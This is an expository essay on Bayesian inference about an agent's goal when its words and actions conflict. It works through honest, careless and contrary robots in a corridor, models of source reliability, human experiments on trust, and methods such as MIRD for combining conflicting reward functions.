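Suppose the observer starts with even odds on the dock and the storeroom, and believes that nine robots in ten are honest and always name their true goal. The tenth is careless and names either place with equal probability. A robot bound for the dock then says "dock" with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and a robot bound for the storeroom says it with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The statement therefore favours the dock by 19 to 1.

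Each step right favours the storeroom by 4 to 1, as before. After *n* steps right,

odds for the storeroom = 4ⁿ / 19

After the robot speaks but before it moves, the storeroom's probability is 0.05. It rises to 0.17 after one step, 0.46 after two, 0.77 after three and 0.93 after four. The statement is slightly stronger evidence than two steps, so the observer does not favor the storeroom until the third.

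### What the conflict does to trust in the speaker

The observer is unsure of both the robot's goal and its honesty, which gives four combinations. For each combination, the table shows the prior probability multiplied by the probability of the robot's statement and the probability of its three steps to the right.

| Robot | Prior | Says "dock" | Three steps right | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
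| Honest, wants the dock | 0.45 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.0036 |
| Honest, wants the storeroom | 0.45 | 0 | 0.512 | 0 |
| Careless, wants the dock | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.0002 |
| Careless, wants the storeroom | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.512 | 0.0128 |

The products add up to 0.0166. The storeroom accounts for 0.0128 of this total, so the probability that the robot wants the storeroom is again 0.77. Honesty accounts for 0.0036, so the probability that the robot is honest has fallen from 0.9 to 0.22. An honest robot could have produced this evidence only if it wanted the dock and slipped three times in a row.

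The robot then gets a new task with two equally likely goals and says which one it is pursuing. If *h* is the probability that the robot is honest, the statement is true with probability *h* + (1 − *h*)/2 and false with probability (1 − *h*)/2. The statement's likelihood ratio is therefore (1 + *h*)/(1 − *h*), which was 19 when *h* was 0.9 and is about 1.55 now.

| Steps right after saying "dock" | Storeroom | Robot is honest | Weight of its next statement |
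|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 19 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 8.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 3.1 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 1.55 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 1.14 to 1 |

Agreement between words and steps changes trust much less than conflict does. If the robot says "dock" and takes three steps left, the probability that it is honest rises only from 0.90 to 0.95. A careless robot names the right place half the time, so being right once is weak evidence of honesty.

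These figures assume that honesty is a fixed trait of each robot. If instead every robot is honest nine times in ten and careless the rest of the time, the storeroom still has a probability of 0.77 after three steps. But the conflict no longer affects how much the observer should trust the robot's next statement, which again counts 19 to 1. One trip cannot show which assumption is right. To tell, the observer needs to know whether false statements tend to come from particular robots.

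### Liars and bad maps

Suppose the dishonest tenth of robots are contrary, meaning that they always name the wrong place. *AutoToM* similarly assumes that speakers who want to hinder others are likely to say things that differ from what they believe. A robot bound for the storeroom now says "dock" with probability 0.1, twice the earlier value, so the statement favours the dock by only 9 to 1. After three steps right, the odds for the storeroom are 64 to 9, a probability of 0.88.

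The conflict has a larger effect on how to interpret the robot's next statement. The robot is honest only if it wants the dock, so the probability that it is honest is 0.12. If it names one of two new goals, that goal is probably the wrong one, because the statement favors the other goal by about 7 to 1.

This reversal depends on there being only two goals. If the new task has ten equally likely destinations, and a contrary robot names one of the nine wrong ones at random, the named destination has a probability of 0.12 and each of the others slightly under 0.10. The named destination is still the best single guess, even though the robot is probably lying.

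Dishonesty is only one of the ways in which words and actions can come apart. Go back to the careless robots, and suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the robot has the dock and the storeroom swapped on its map. It still names its goal correctly if it is honest, but it walks the wrong way. The probability of three steps right is then

- for a robot that wants the dock: 0.95 × 0.008 + 0.05 × 0.512 = 0.0332
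- for a robot that wants the storeroom: 0.95 × 0.512 + 0.05 × 0.008 = 0.4868

The steps now favour the storeroom by 14.7 to 1, down from 64 to 1. The statement still favours the dock by 19 to 1, so the dock is again the more likely goal, with a probability of 0.56.

The two most probable explanations are that the robot made a false statement but has a good map, and that it told the truth but has a swapped map. Each has a posterior probability of about 0.44, because a false statement and a swapped map had the same prior probability of 0.05. The remaining 0.13 is the probability that the robot told the truth, has a good map and slipped three times, which makes the dock the more probable goal.

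A small change in the chance of a bad map can change which goal is more probable. At 3.6 per cent the two goals are equally probable, and at 1 per cent the storeroom is more probable, at 0.67. Few observers could say whether one robot in a hundred or one in twenty has its map reversed, so looking for new evidence would help an observer more than refining that estimate. The observer could show the robot a correct map. If the robot then took two steps back to the left, the dock's probability would rise to 0.95.

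The observer here weighs combinations of goal and belief, as Ying and colleagues do in their study of belief statements, but must also infer the speaker's honesty.

The table compares these explanations after the same statement and three steps. It also includes an observer who ignores the statement and one who assumes it must be true.

| What the observer assumes | Storeroom | Robot is honest | Its next statement |
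|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest robots name a place at random | 0.77 | 0.22 | 1.55 to 1 in favour |
| Dishonest robots name the wrong place | 0.88 | 0.12 | 7.1 to 1 against |
| Random naming, 5% chance of a swapped map | 0.44 | 0.53 | 3.3 to 1 in favour |
| Wrong naming, 5% chance of a swapped map | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.6 to 1 against |
| Statements carry no information | 0.98 | – | No weight |
| Statements are always true | 0 | 1 | Conclusive |

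Every row uses the same words, steps and even starting odds, but the storeroom's probability ranges from 0 to 0.98.

### The most that one statement can do

If a robot would make a particular statement 5 per cent of the time when it is false, hearing that statement can multiply the odds that it is true by at most 20, however clear or emphatic it is. This limit exists because the probability of hearing the statement when it is true cannot be more than 1.

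In the corridor, this means actions can fairly easily outweigh even very reliable statements. Halving the chance of a false statement doubles the statement's weight, but half a step provides enough evidence to offset that. If the robot made this statement falsely one time in a million, ten steps right would be enough to make the goals equally probable.

A chain of speakers lowers the limit further. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensic science, gives the rule for evidence that arrives through a witness:

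P(report | goal) = P(report | event) × P(event | goal) + P(report | no event) × P(no event | goal)

Suppose the observer did not hear the robot and relies on a colleague, who misreports the robot's words one time in ten by naming the other place. The colleague will report that the robot said "dock" with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86 if the robot wants the dock, and 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14 if it wants the storeroom. The ratio falls from 19, when the observer hears the robot directly, to about 6. Even if the robot never said anything false, the colleague's report would favor the dock by only 9 to 1.

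An observer at the other extreme treats statements as infallible and so can never recover from a false one. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the advice to avoid probabilities of 0 and 1 "Cromwell's rule", after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken.

A very small doubt about the robot's honesty lets the observer learn from its actions again. If the robot is honest with probability 0.99, and careless otherwise, its statement favours the goal it names by 199 to 1. The storeroom's probability is then 0.24 after three steps and 0.56 after four. Young and de‐Wit (2025), in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, apply this kind of correction to people's answers. They enter participants' ratings of 0 or 100 per cent into their model as 0.01 or 0.99, because people who give such answers probably don't mean that no evidence could change their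 minds.

Evidence from actions is limited in the same way, because the robot's map may be wrong. With a 5 per cent chance of a swapped map, steps to the right can never favour the storeroom by more than 19 to 1. The statement favours the dock by 19 to 1, so the storeroom can approach even odds but never pass them, however far the robot walks. The robot's behaviour at the storeroom would show which goal it has, because a robot that wanted the dock would see its mistake there.

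### Evidence that shares a cause

The calculations so far multiply by 4 for every step, which assumes the robot decides again at each step which way to go. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* makes the same assumption and states that it accounts only for unsystematic deviations from the best plan. A real robot often decides once and then carries out that decision.

Suppose the robot picks a direction before setting off, choosing the direction of its goal with probability 0.8, and then keeps going that way. The first step right favours the storeroom by 4 to 1. The second and third steps add no evidence, because the robot was certain to take them once it had chosen its direction. After three steps, the odds for the storeroom are 4 to 19, a probability of 0.17, compared with 0.77 when the steps were independent. The probability that the robot is honest is 0.78, so its next statement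 would still favour the goal it names by about 8 to 1.

The observer may not know whether the robot decided once or decides afresh at each step. If it thinks the two are equally likely, the three steps together favour the storeroom by 6.3 to 1. The storeroom's probability is then 0.25, so the possibility of a single decision is enough to reverse the original conclusion.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this overcounting by treating the plan as another unknown. Three more steps down the same corridor may then add no new evidence, but turning back after the plan fails does, because the robot has made a new decision.

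Repeated statements raise the same problem. If a robot says "I am going to the dock" three times before moving, the second and third statements only help to rule out a careless robot, because a robot that is honest once is honest every time. A robot bound for the dock says "dock" three times with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.9125, and a robot bound for the storeroom does so with probability 0.0125. The correct ratio is therefore 73 to 1, whereas multiplying the ratios for the three statements gives 19³, or 6,859 to 1. With contrary robots the ratio is still 9 to 1, because a contrary robot repeats the same lie each time.

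Reports from separate speakers can also share a cause. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* models independent sources as ones whose reports depend only on the fact in question, not on each other. Two robots that had read the same faulty schedule would not meet that condition. If both announced that a third robot was going to the dock, an observer who multiplied the two likelihood ratios would count the schedule's evidence twice.

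### How philosophers model unreliable witnesses

The careless and contrary robots correspond to two models from Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that uses probability to study belief. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares them. Both models assign one probability to a claim being true and another to its source being reliable, and update the two together after each report.

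In the model of Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a reliable source always tells the truth and an unreliable one answers at random. If *r* is the probability that the source is reliable, and *a* is the probability that an unreliable source would make this particular report, then

P(reliable | report) = P(claim) × *r* / (P(claim) × *r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*)

The careless robot is the case with *r* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.5. The formula gives the same result whatever the order of the evidence. Suppose the observer first watches the robot take three steps to the right, so that the dock has a probability of 1/65. If the robot then says "dock", the formula gives a reliability of 0.22, the same as when it spoke first.

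The observer's trust in the robot rises when P(claim) is greater than *a*, the probability that an unreliable robot would make the claim, and falls when it is smaller. If *a* is one half, any claim the observer thought more likely false than true lowers trust. But a surprising claim can raise trust if an unreliable robot would rarely make it. For example, a careless robot might say "I am going to the roof" only one time in a thousand. If the observer gives the roof a prior probability of one in a hundred, the announcement raises the observer's estimate of the robot's reliability from 0.9 to 0.99.

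Erik Olsson's model allows for more kinds of speaker. Each source tells the truth with some unknown probability from 0 to 1. A source at 0.5 is guessing, and one at 0 always lies. The observer has a distribution over these probabilities, and a report's likelihood ratio is *M*/(1 − *M*), where *M* is the distribution's mean. The contrary robot is a special case, with nine tenths of the distribution at 1 and the rest at 0.

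A smoother distribution over the robot's truthfulness leads to very different expectations about its future statements. Suppose the observer began by treating every truthfulness value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then heard eight statements that turned out to be true. The average is again 0.9. If the robot now says "dock" and takes three steps right, the storeroom has the same probability as with contrary robots, 0.88. But the robot's next statement has a 0.83 probability of being true, so it is evidence for its claim by almost 5 to 1. This observer never expected the robot to be perfect, so one probable falsehood after eight truths changes its opinion only a little. An observer who thought all robots were either honest or contrary would treat the same statement as evidence against its claim by 7 to 1.

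Merdes and colleagues also explain why an observer should not update the goal and the speaker's reliability separately. After the three steps, each depends on the other. If the robot wants the dock, it is almost certainly honest, and if it wants the storeroom, it is certainly careless. An observer who remembers only the figures 0.77 and 0.22 cannot recover that dependence.

Suppose the robot now says, on the same trip, "I am going to the storeroom." Its goal has not changed, so it has contradicted itself, which an honest robot could not do. The robot must therefore be careless, its statements carry no information, and the steps alone give the storeroom a probability of 0.98. An observer that kept only the two summary figures multiplies its odds of 3.4 by 1.55 and gets a probability of 0.84, because it still gives the robot's statements some weight.

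Calculating with all the evidence at once avoids the error, but Merdes and colleagues see a difficulty in the fact that the revised reliability then plays no part in the conclusion about the goal. In the corridor example, the observer could calculate the 0.77 from the ratios of 19 and 64 without working out that the robot's reliability had fallen to 0.22. The revised reliability is useful only for predicting later statements. The conclusion depends on how reliable the observer initially assumed the speaker to be, and more reports about the same claim do not remove that dependence.

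In simulations, observers using the simpler, step-by-step version of either model heard ten reports about one claim from a single source. The source's true reliability varied from 0 to 1, and each observer's initial trust in it was about two thirds. When observers had no prior knowledge of the claim, revising their trust made them almost no more or less accurate than keeping it fixed. No observer could recognise a consistent liar, because ten consistent lies look just like ten consistent truths to someone who already leans towards believing the source.

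Observers who knew how often such claims were true could detect liars in some cases, although large errors remained. This suggests that lies are hard to detect when there is nothing to compare the reports with. The observer in the corridor is better off because the robot's steps provide evidence about its goal separate from its words. If the observer also sees where the robot stops, it can check the statement against a known outcome.

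Both models assume that the observer knows how an unreliable source behaves. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, ask what follows if the observer is unsure of the whole account of how a message arises. They start from a list of properties that Bayesian reasoning has, and drop one, homogeneity. Under homogeneity, only the ratio between a message's probabilities matters, so a message that becomes ten times rarer under every possibility leads to the same conclusion. They prove that an observer who keeps the other properties still reasons by Bayes' rule, but with a mixture of two accounts:

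probability of the message = τ × (stated account) + (1 − τ) × (alternative account)

Here τ is the observer's trust in the stated account. The careless robot is an example with τ = 0.9. Under the stated account the robot always names its goal, and under the alternative it tosses a coin.

The mixture makes a rare message weaker evidence. Suppose the observer's utterance model gives a sentence a probability of 0.9 if the robot wants the dock and 0.1 if it wants the storeroom. The observer thinks the model has a 0.9 probability of being right, and that if it is wrong, the sentence has a probability of 0.1 under either goal. The sentence then favours the dock by 8.2 to 1. If the model's two probabilities were 0.009 and 0.001, their ratio would still be 9, but the sentence would favour the dock by only 1.7 to 1. The observer's trust in the model would also fall from 0.9 to 0.31, because the sentence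 would be more probable if the model were wrong.

As noted earlier, the improbability of an exact sentence does no harm when a language model scores it, but this holds only for an observer who is certain of the scores. For anyone else, a sentence that is unlikely under every goal is a reason to suspect that something else produced it. Noor and Yang give the example of a work acquaintance who emails to ask for money, a request so unlikely that the recipient suspects a scam. They also cite an experiment by Saeed in which making a signal proportionally rarer under both possibilities changed people's average conclusions, as the mixture allows.

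### Whether people revise their trust

In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) tested whether an unlikely claim makes people trust its source less. In one experiment, 131 people rated the reliability of sources such as a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict on a scale from 0 to 10. They then read a claim by the source and rated the source's reliability again. Some claims were expected, such as that drinking plenty is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and others were unexpected, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for it.

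Expected claims raised the ratings by 0.45 points on average, and unexpected ones lowered them by 1.12. In a repeat with 79 people, expected claims raised the ratings by a similar 0.51 points, but unexpected ones lowered them by only 0.20, too little to distinguish from no change. The loss of trust is therefore less certain than the gain, although in the corridor the loss should be much larger. Participants had no proof that the unexpected claims were false, so they were in a similar position to an observer who has seen the robot take a step or two.

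In two companion experiments, participants rated how convincing the claims themselves were. Learning that an unreliable source had made a claim lowered its rating by 0.72 points in one experiment and 1.73 in the other. Collins and colleagues take this as evidence that people treat some sources' claims as reasons to believe the opposite, which Olsson's model allows. The finding fits contrary robots better than careless ones, whose words should leave belief unchanged. However, people might rate a claim as less convincing when it comes from an unreliable source, yet think it no less likely to be true.

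A change in how much people trust a source should also affect how they judge its next statement. Collins and colleagues tested this with 416 people, who read two claims by one source on different topics and rated only the second. For example, a nurse who had recommended valium for a cough might then say that a new medicine prevents heart attacks. People found the second claim less convincing, by 0.64 points out of 10, when the first had been unexpected rather than expected. Nobody had asked them to think about reliability, so they seem to have revised their trust unprompted.

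Young and de‐Wit's study is closer to the corridor example because people saw a source contradict separate evidence. The 724 participants watched a cartoon in which a woman told a man what neutral experts had found about a government's tax policy, then showed him a newspaper's verdict on it. The experts' evidence ranged from strongly against the newspaper's claim to strongly in favour. Participants judged what the man should think of the newspaper and then how far he should believe its claim about a crime policy, for which they had no evidence.

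People rated the newspaper as more biased and less expert the more the evidence contradicted it. Both ratings changed more than the researchers' Bayesian model predicted. For each step towards support on a five-step scale from strong conflict to strong support, bias ratings fell by 4.7 points out of 100, compared with a predicted 1.1, and expertise ratings rose by 3.3 points, compared with a predicted 1.7.

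Yet the earlier conflict had no statistically significant effect on how much people believed the newspaper's second claim. The model had predicted a small effect, and the results did not differ significantly from that prediction either. The participants knew nothing about the newspaper beforehand, so they had little trust in it to begin with. Together with the experiment on paired claims, the study leaves unclear how much a single conflict changes people's response to the next statement, even when it clearly changes their opinion of the speaker.

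The direction of the second claim had a larger effect. A newspaper that called one policy harmful and the next beneficial, or the reverse, was 11 points out of 100 more persuasive the second time than one that gave the same verdict twice. The model predicted a difference of about 3 points. Treating the speaker as careless or contrary does not explain this, but treating it as biased does. Suppose the dishonest tenth of robots say "dock" wherever they are going. After this robot says "dock" and takes three steps right, it is honest with probability 0.12. If it says "dock" again on a new trip, the statement favors the dock by only 1.14 to 1. If it says "storeroom", the observer should believe it, because a biased robot would never say that.

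Trust in a source can recover when other sources agree with it. In *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018) asked 100 people to estimate the chance of a stock-market crash within six months, and the average answer was 0.29. When an economist announced that a crash was certain, participants trusted the economist less but also thought a crash more likely. Their trust rose again as other economists made the same prediction. It then fell when they learned that all the economists had studied at the same school and used the same models, evidently because they saw that agreement means less when it has a common cause.

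Agreement between sources can raise trust even when nobody learns the right answer. *The Delusional Hedge Algorithm as a Model of Human Learning* (2024) reports that people came to trust a doubtful source more if it often agreed with one they already trusted. In the corridor, the robot's steps could be the trusted source, although people may not treat movements that way. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Robots Need Body Language?* that conflicts between a robot's signals harmed viewers' confidence and trust less than expected.

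Learning to believe the opposite of what a source says takes more evidence. In *Mechanisms of mistrust* (Schulz, Streicher and colleagues, 2025), people chose between a blue and a green policy after seeing which one each of a news station's five experts endorsed. One station's experts were right three quarters of the time, and another's were right a quarter of the time. The second station was just as informative as the first to anyone who reversed its advice.

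The 123 people who saw the right answer after every choice began to reverse the misleading station's advice within 28 rounds, and by the end they did almost as well with it as with the helpful one. Another 111 people saw only the opinions of a second panel, whose members were right three quarters of the time. They did worse than chance with the misleading station in the first half, and by the end they were about as accurate as if they had ignored it. An ideal Bayesian learner did nearly as well with the panel's opinions as with the right answers, so the opinions contained enough information for people to have done better.

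This is partly because people began by expecting the stations to be helpful. In the version with weaker feedback, their choices fitted a starting belief that each expert would be right 68 per cent of the time. An observer who sees only a few of the robot's steps gets the weaker feedback, and one who sees where it stops gets the stronger. On this evidence, people who watched a contrary robot go all the way to the storeroom on several trips would learn to expect the opposite of what it said. People who saw only the first few steps of each trip would be more likely to ignore what it said.

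## When the model of the speaker is wrong

The calculations so far assume that the observer has considered the true explanation, whether the robot is careless, contrary or has its map reversed. A misspecified model leaves out or gets wrong how the robot's goal produces its words or actions, so the true explanation may not be among those the observer considers. A conflict between the robot's words and actions is often the first sign of this, but the posterior doesn't show that the model is wrong.

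### What happens when nothing fits

Suppose the observer thinks that robots misstate their goal only one time in a thousand. The robot says "I am going to the dock" and takes five steps right. If it wants the dock, the probability of this evidence is 0.999 × 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. If it wants the storeroom, the probability is 0.001 × 0.8⁵, or 0.00033. Both goals fit the evidence poorly. By comparison, a robot that wanted the dock would say so and take five steps left with probability 0.33, a thousand times as high. But when the observer normalises, dividing each figure by their sum, each goal gets a posterior probability of about one half, and the posteriors no longer show how poorly both goals fit.

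The even split depends on the rate of false statements the observer assumed. The same evidence would favour the storeroom by 10 to 1 if that rate were one in a hundred, and the dock by 10 to 1 if it were one in ten thousand. Observers using these different rates would make almost identical predictions about ordinary robots, and it would take thousands of checked statements to show which rate was right. All of the rates may be wrong for this robot. If the recording plays whenever the motor starts, and a sloping floor rolls the robot to the right, then neither the sentence nor the steps carry any information about the goal.

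More evidence can make this worse. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) uses a fair coin to illustrate why Bayesian methods are so often nearly certain about evolutionary trees. An observer considers only two hypotheses, both equally wrong: that the coin lands heads 40 per cent of the time, or 60 per cent. Yet after 1,000 tosses, one of them has a posterior above 0.99 in about 73 per cent of cases, and after a million tosses in 99 per cent. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes the same false certainty with hypotheses of 0.2 and 0.8, the figures we used for the corridor. If a robot wandered at random for 100 steps along a very long corridor, our observer would end up more than 99 per cent sure of one goal about three times in four.

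When one hypothesis is less wrong than the other, its posterior eventually approaches 1, but this can take many observations. If a fair coin is tossed 1,000 times and the two hypotheses put the chance of heads at 42 and 60 per cent, the worse one, 60 per cent, still ends up with a posterior above 0.99 in about 15 per cent of cases. Yang and Zhu point out that this happens only when the two hypotheses are wrong in opposite directions.

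### Toast, cake and a flight

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies a machine that has inferred two conflicting reward functions for the same person. Alice says she wants avocado toast, but she almost always chooses cake. A program that learns from language infers with confidence that she prefers toast, and one that learns from choices infers with equal confidence that she prefers cake. At least one program has a bad model of Alice. She may have said "toast" to impress her friends, or she may really want to eat healthily but give in when she sees the cake.

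In their other example, an assistant has to book Alice a flight. She has asked for the shortest one, but in the past she has usually bought cheap ones. The assistant turns each source into a reward function. The one based on her request subtracts 1 point per dollar and 9 per hour, and the one based on her purchases subtracts 9 per dollar and 1 per hour. The table shows the scores of the four available flights under each reward function and under the average of the two, which subtracts 5 points per dollar and 5 per hour.

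| Flight | From her request | From her purchases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 |

Alice's request points to the 9-dollar flight, and her purchases point to the 1-dollar flight. Averaging the two leads to the 2-dollar, 5-hour flight, which neither source supports. Her request implies that an hour of her time is worth nine dollars to her, and her purchases imply that it is worth eleven cents. The 2-dollar flight might be a sensible compromise if an hour were worth about a dollar to her, but neither source implies that value.

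The average also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Doubling both numbers in a reward function leaves its ranking of the flights unchanged, so the request could equally well have been translated as 2 points per dollar and 18 per hour. The 6-dollar flight would then rank first under the average.

### Normal errors and heavy-tailed errors

Averaging is what Bayes' rule recommends if the observer assumes that each source reports the true weights with normally distributed (Gaussian) errors of the same size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues include this method as a baseline. If *a* and *b* are the two sources' values for some weight, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the probability of a candidate value θ falls with the sum of its squared distances from the two. That sum can be rewritten:

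(θ − a)² + (θ − b)² = 2(θ − (a + b)/2)² + (a − b)²/2

The size of the disagreement appears only in the last term. That term is the same for every θ, so normalising removes it. The result is a normal distribution centred halfway between the sources, with a standard deviation of 0.71 however far apart they are.

For Alice's flight, both weights have a posterior centred on 5. The posterior would be the same if her request and her purchases had both indicated 5. The assistant assigns a probability of about 92 per cent to the 2-dollar flight being best for her, and about four in a million to the flight she asked for.

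Gagnon (2021), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, traces this behaviour to the thin tails of the normal distribution. A value far from either source is so improbable under that source that only values near the middle remain plausible. If the two sources give 1 and 9, each with errors of standard deviation 1, the midpoint is about nine million times as probable as either end.

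Heavy-tailed distributions, under which large errors are rare but plausible, give a different result. Suppose the observer keeps normal errors for Alice's purchases but uses a heavy-tailed Student distribution with one degree of freedom for her request. The posterior for the weight on hours then peaks at about 1.25, close to the 1 that her purchases imply. If her request had implied 19 instead of 9, the peak would be even closer to 1. *Robustness to outliers in location-scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (Desgagné, 2015) describes a similar pattern, in which an observation that moves away from the others gains influence up to a threshold and then loses it.

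Heavier tails remove more of an outlying source's influence. Gagnon shows that in regression, where the size of the errors is also unknown, a Student distribution leaves a trace of the rejected information, while tails that fall more slowly leave none. Even those tails fail when a source is moderately wrong but extremely confident, and for this case Gagnon proposes tails that stop falling. The careless robots in the corridor work similarly, because the chance of a random answer gives every statement a minimum probability.

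Even with heavy tails, the observer must still decide which source to drop. Desgagné notes that the conflict resolves in favour of the source with the lightest tails, so the observer effectively picks the winner beforehand by choosing the tails. If both of Alice's sources have the same heavy-tailed errors, the posterior has two equal peaks, near 1 and near 9. Desgagné's result for repeated observations avoids this tie by requiring the sound observations to outnumber the outliers on either side, but one request and one purchase history contain no majority. O'Hagan and Pericchi review the proofs in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* and conclude that they cover only fairly simple models, far less complex than those in everyday use.

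### Widening the posterior instead of choosing a winner

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that the machine should fall back on a broader distribution over reward functions rather than pick a source. It should then keep its options open and find out more. They set four requirements for such a distribution.

One source may be right about cost and the other about time, so the distribution should include every reward function that takes each of its weights from one source or the other.

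*Intermediate trade-offs.* The true rate of exchange may lie between the rates inferred from each source, so the distribution should cover that whole range. Each of Alice's four flights is best at some rate between eleven cents and nine dollars an hour, so the assistant should treat all four as possible choices until it has checked with her.

*Informativeness* means that when the two sources lead to the same behaviour, the distribution should lead to it too. If both sources would have a household robot wash dishes with soap, the robot shouldn't have to ask whether to use it.

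*Balance.* The behaviour that each source recommends should turn up about equally often.

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), works with the behaviour that the two reward functions would produce. It generates each sample in four steps:

1. Draw a mixing proportion at random between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of runs. In each run an agent pursues one of the two reward functions, which the mixing proportion selects by chance.
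3. Treat all the runs as the work of a single agent, and use inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward function that would reproduce their average behaviour.
4. Add that reward function to the collection, and start again with a new proportion.

Suppose the method simulates ten of Alice's meals, and seven are toast and three are cake. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 would choose toast seven times in ten if it valued toast 0.85 points above cake, so this sample implies a mild preference for toast. Other samples will imply a preference for cake or a stronger preference for toast.

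Each sampled reward function reproduces a blend of the two behaviours. This guarantees that, whatever Alice's true reward function is, an agent following any sample earns on average at least as much true reward as one following the worse of the two sources. The guarantee may seem weak, because tossing a coin to decide which source to follow provides it too. For Alice's flights, the simple average does better, since its worst score is −47 and the worse source can score −82.

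But averaging can fall below that floor. Suppose the 2-dollar flight leaves from a distant airport and the others leave from one near Alice's home. Neither reward function gives any weight to the airport, because the flight that scores highest under each one leaves from the nearby airport. The 2-dollar flight scores highest under the averaged reward function, so Alice has to go to the distant airport. If she minds that enough, the result is worse than following either source. MIRD avoids this because the flights it blends almost never leave from the distant airport.

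The drawback of this guarantee is that a distribution confined to blends of two behaviours leaves out many mixed weights. It can also miss intermediate trade-offs when the sources differ on more than one feature, as they do for the flight. A variant called MIRD-IF, for independent features, also simulates agents that pursue the mixed reward functions. The table shows how Krasheninnikov and colleagues rate four of the seven methods they compare.

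| Method | Mixed weights | Intermediate trade-offs | Informativeness | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | No | No | If all behaviour agrees | No |
| Normal errors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MIRD | No | No | Feature by feature | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Only if the mixed rewards agree too | Yes |

The normal distribution passes twice because its density is never exactly zero. This standard is generous, since a four-in-a-million chance of the flight Alice asked for would count as covering it.

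### A robot in a kitchen

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the methods in a small simulated kitchen. A robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into either cake or avocado toast, and none of these steps can be undone. The robot plans with a version of attainable utility preservation, which penalises an action according to how much it reduces the reward the robot could still obtain under the sampled reward functions. This should make the robot keep doing useful work but stop before it destroys an option that might matter.

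When one source rewards only cake and the other only toast, the sensible course is to make dough and stop. In the experiment, the reward for cake varied between 0.01 and 0.7, while the reward for toast stayed at 1. The weighted sum always led to toast. The two MIRD methods were the least likely to favor the food with the larger reward, although they sometimes failed to make dough from the flour.

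When the sources agree, the robot should act. In one test, a hand-written reward function gave cake a value of 1, and a second reward function, inferred from somebody having already baked a cake, gave it about 0.1. The robot made another cake under every method except the one with normal errors. That method's posterior for the value of cake had a mean of 0.55 and a fixed standard deviation of 0.71, which leaves a 22 per cent chance that Alice dislikes cake. A fixed width is too wide when the sources nearly agree and too narrow when they are far apart.

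In the most instructive test, the right action depends on whether the sources are wrong about their favourite meals. One source values cake at 3 and pasta at 1, and the other values toast at 3 and pasta at 1. An agent following either source would never make pasta, so a robot that takes the sources to be informative should make dough, as it does with MIRD. But if each source is wrong about its favourite, cake and toast are worth nothing and pasta is the best meal available, so the robot should save the flour, as it does with MIRD-IF. Krasheninnikov and colleagues score the same kitchen task under both assumptions, and the methods that pass one test fail the other. A robot that relies more on what its sources have in common is less protected when they share a mistake.

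### What a wide posterior costs

A robot that keeps every option open may do nothing. Some of the idleness in the kitchen was an accident of MIRD's inverse reinforcement learning step, which sometimes gave dough a negative value when its data covered only toast. The rest of the problem is more general, because flights sell out while Alice's assistant waits, and a robot that always saves the flour never feeds anyone.

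Widening also makes no difference to some decisions. If the assistant must book now and maximises expected reward, only the average weights matter for reward functions like these, so it picks the same 2-dollar flight whether its distribution centred on 5 and 5 is wide or narrow. The extra width is useful only if the assistant can learn more before it acts, or gives special weight to bad outcomes. Krasheninnikov and colleagues assume it can learn more, but they did not test how well their distributions guide its questions.

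The other objection is that MIRD treats the two sources equally. It receives two finished reward functions and no record of the evidence behind them, so a preference inferred from one purchase counts as much as one inferred from two hundred. If Alice's employer booked all her earlier flights, they are poor evidence of what she wants, and an assistant that knows this should rely on her request. The method could accommodate this by drawing mixing proportions that favour one source, but someone would then have to decide how much to favour it, and the method would lose the balance that protects against a wrong decision.

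Observers who know that something is wrong usually have some idea what it is, so I think the method is best seen as a fallback for those who have none.

### Modelling the cause

The alternative is to repair the model by adding Alice's wish to impress her friends or her weakness for cake. Krasheninnikov and colleagues accept that this would help but doubt that any model of a person will be perfect. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* showed that even a nearly perfect model may not be enough. Economists who combine survey answers with purchases face the same difficulty. According to *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025), earlier work has had to limit how far the preferences behind what people say and what they buy can differ, or make other strong assumptions about how they are related.

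A joint model can still work well when some of its assumptions about feedback are wrong. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) infer a single reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stop signals, with a separate likelihood for each. In one simulated grid world, this method scored 100 and averaging separately learned rewards scored 55, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly optimal. They then made the simulated feedback differ from what the likelihoods assumed. When the error affected only the comparisons, ratings or stops, the joint method kept at least 90 per cent of its performance. Learning from a single faulty type of feedback kept as little as 10 per cent.

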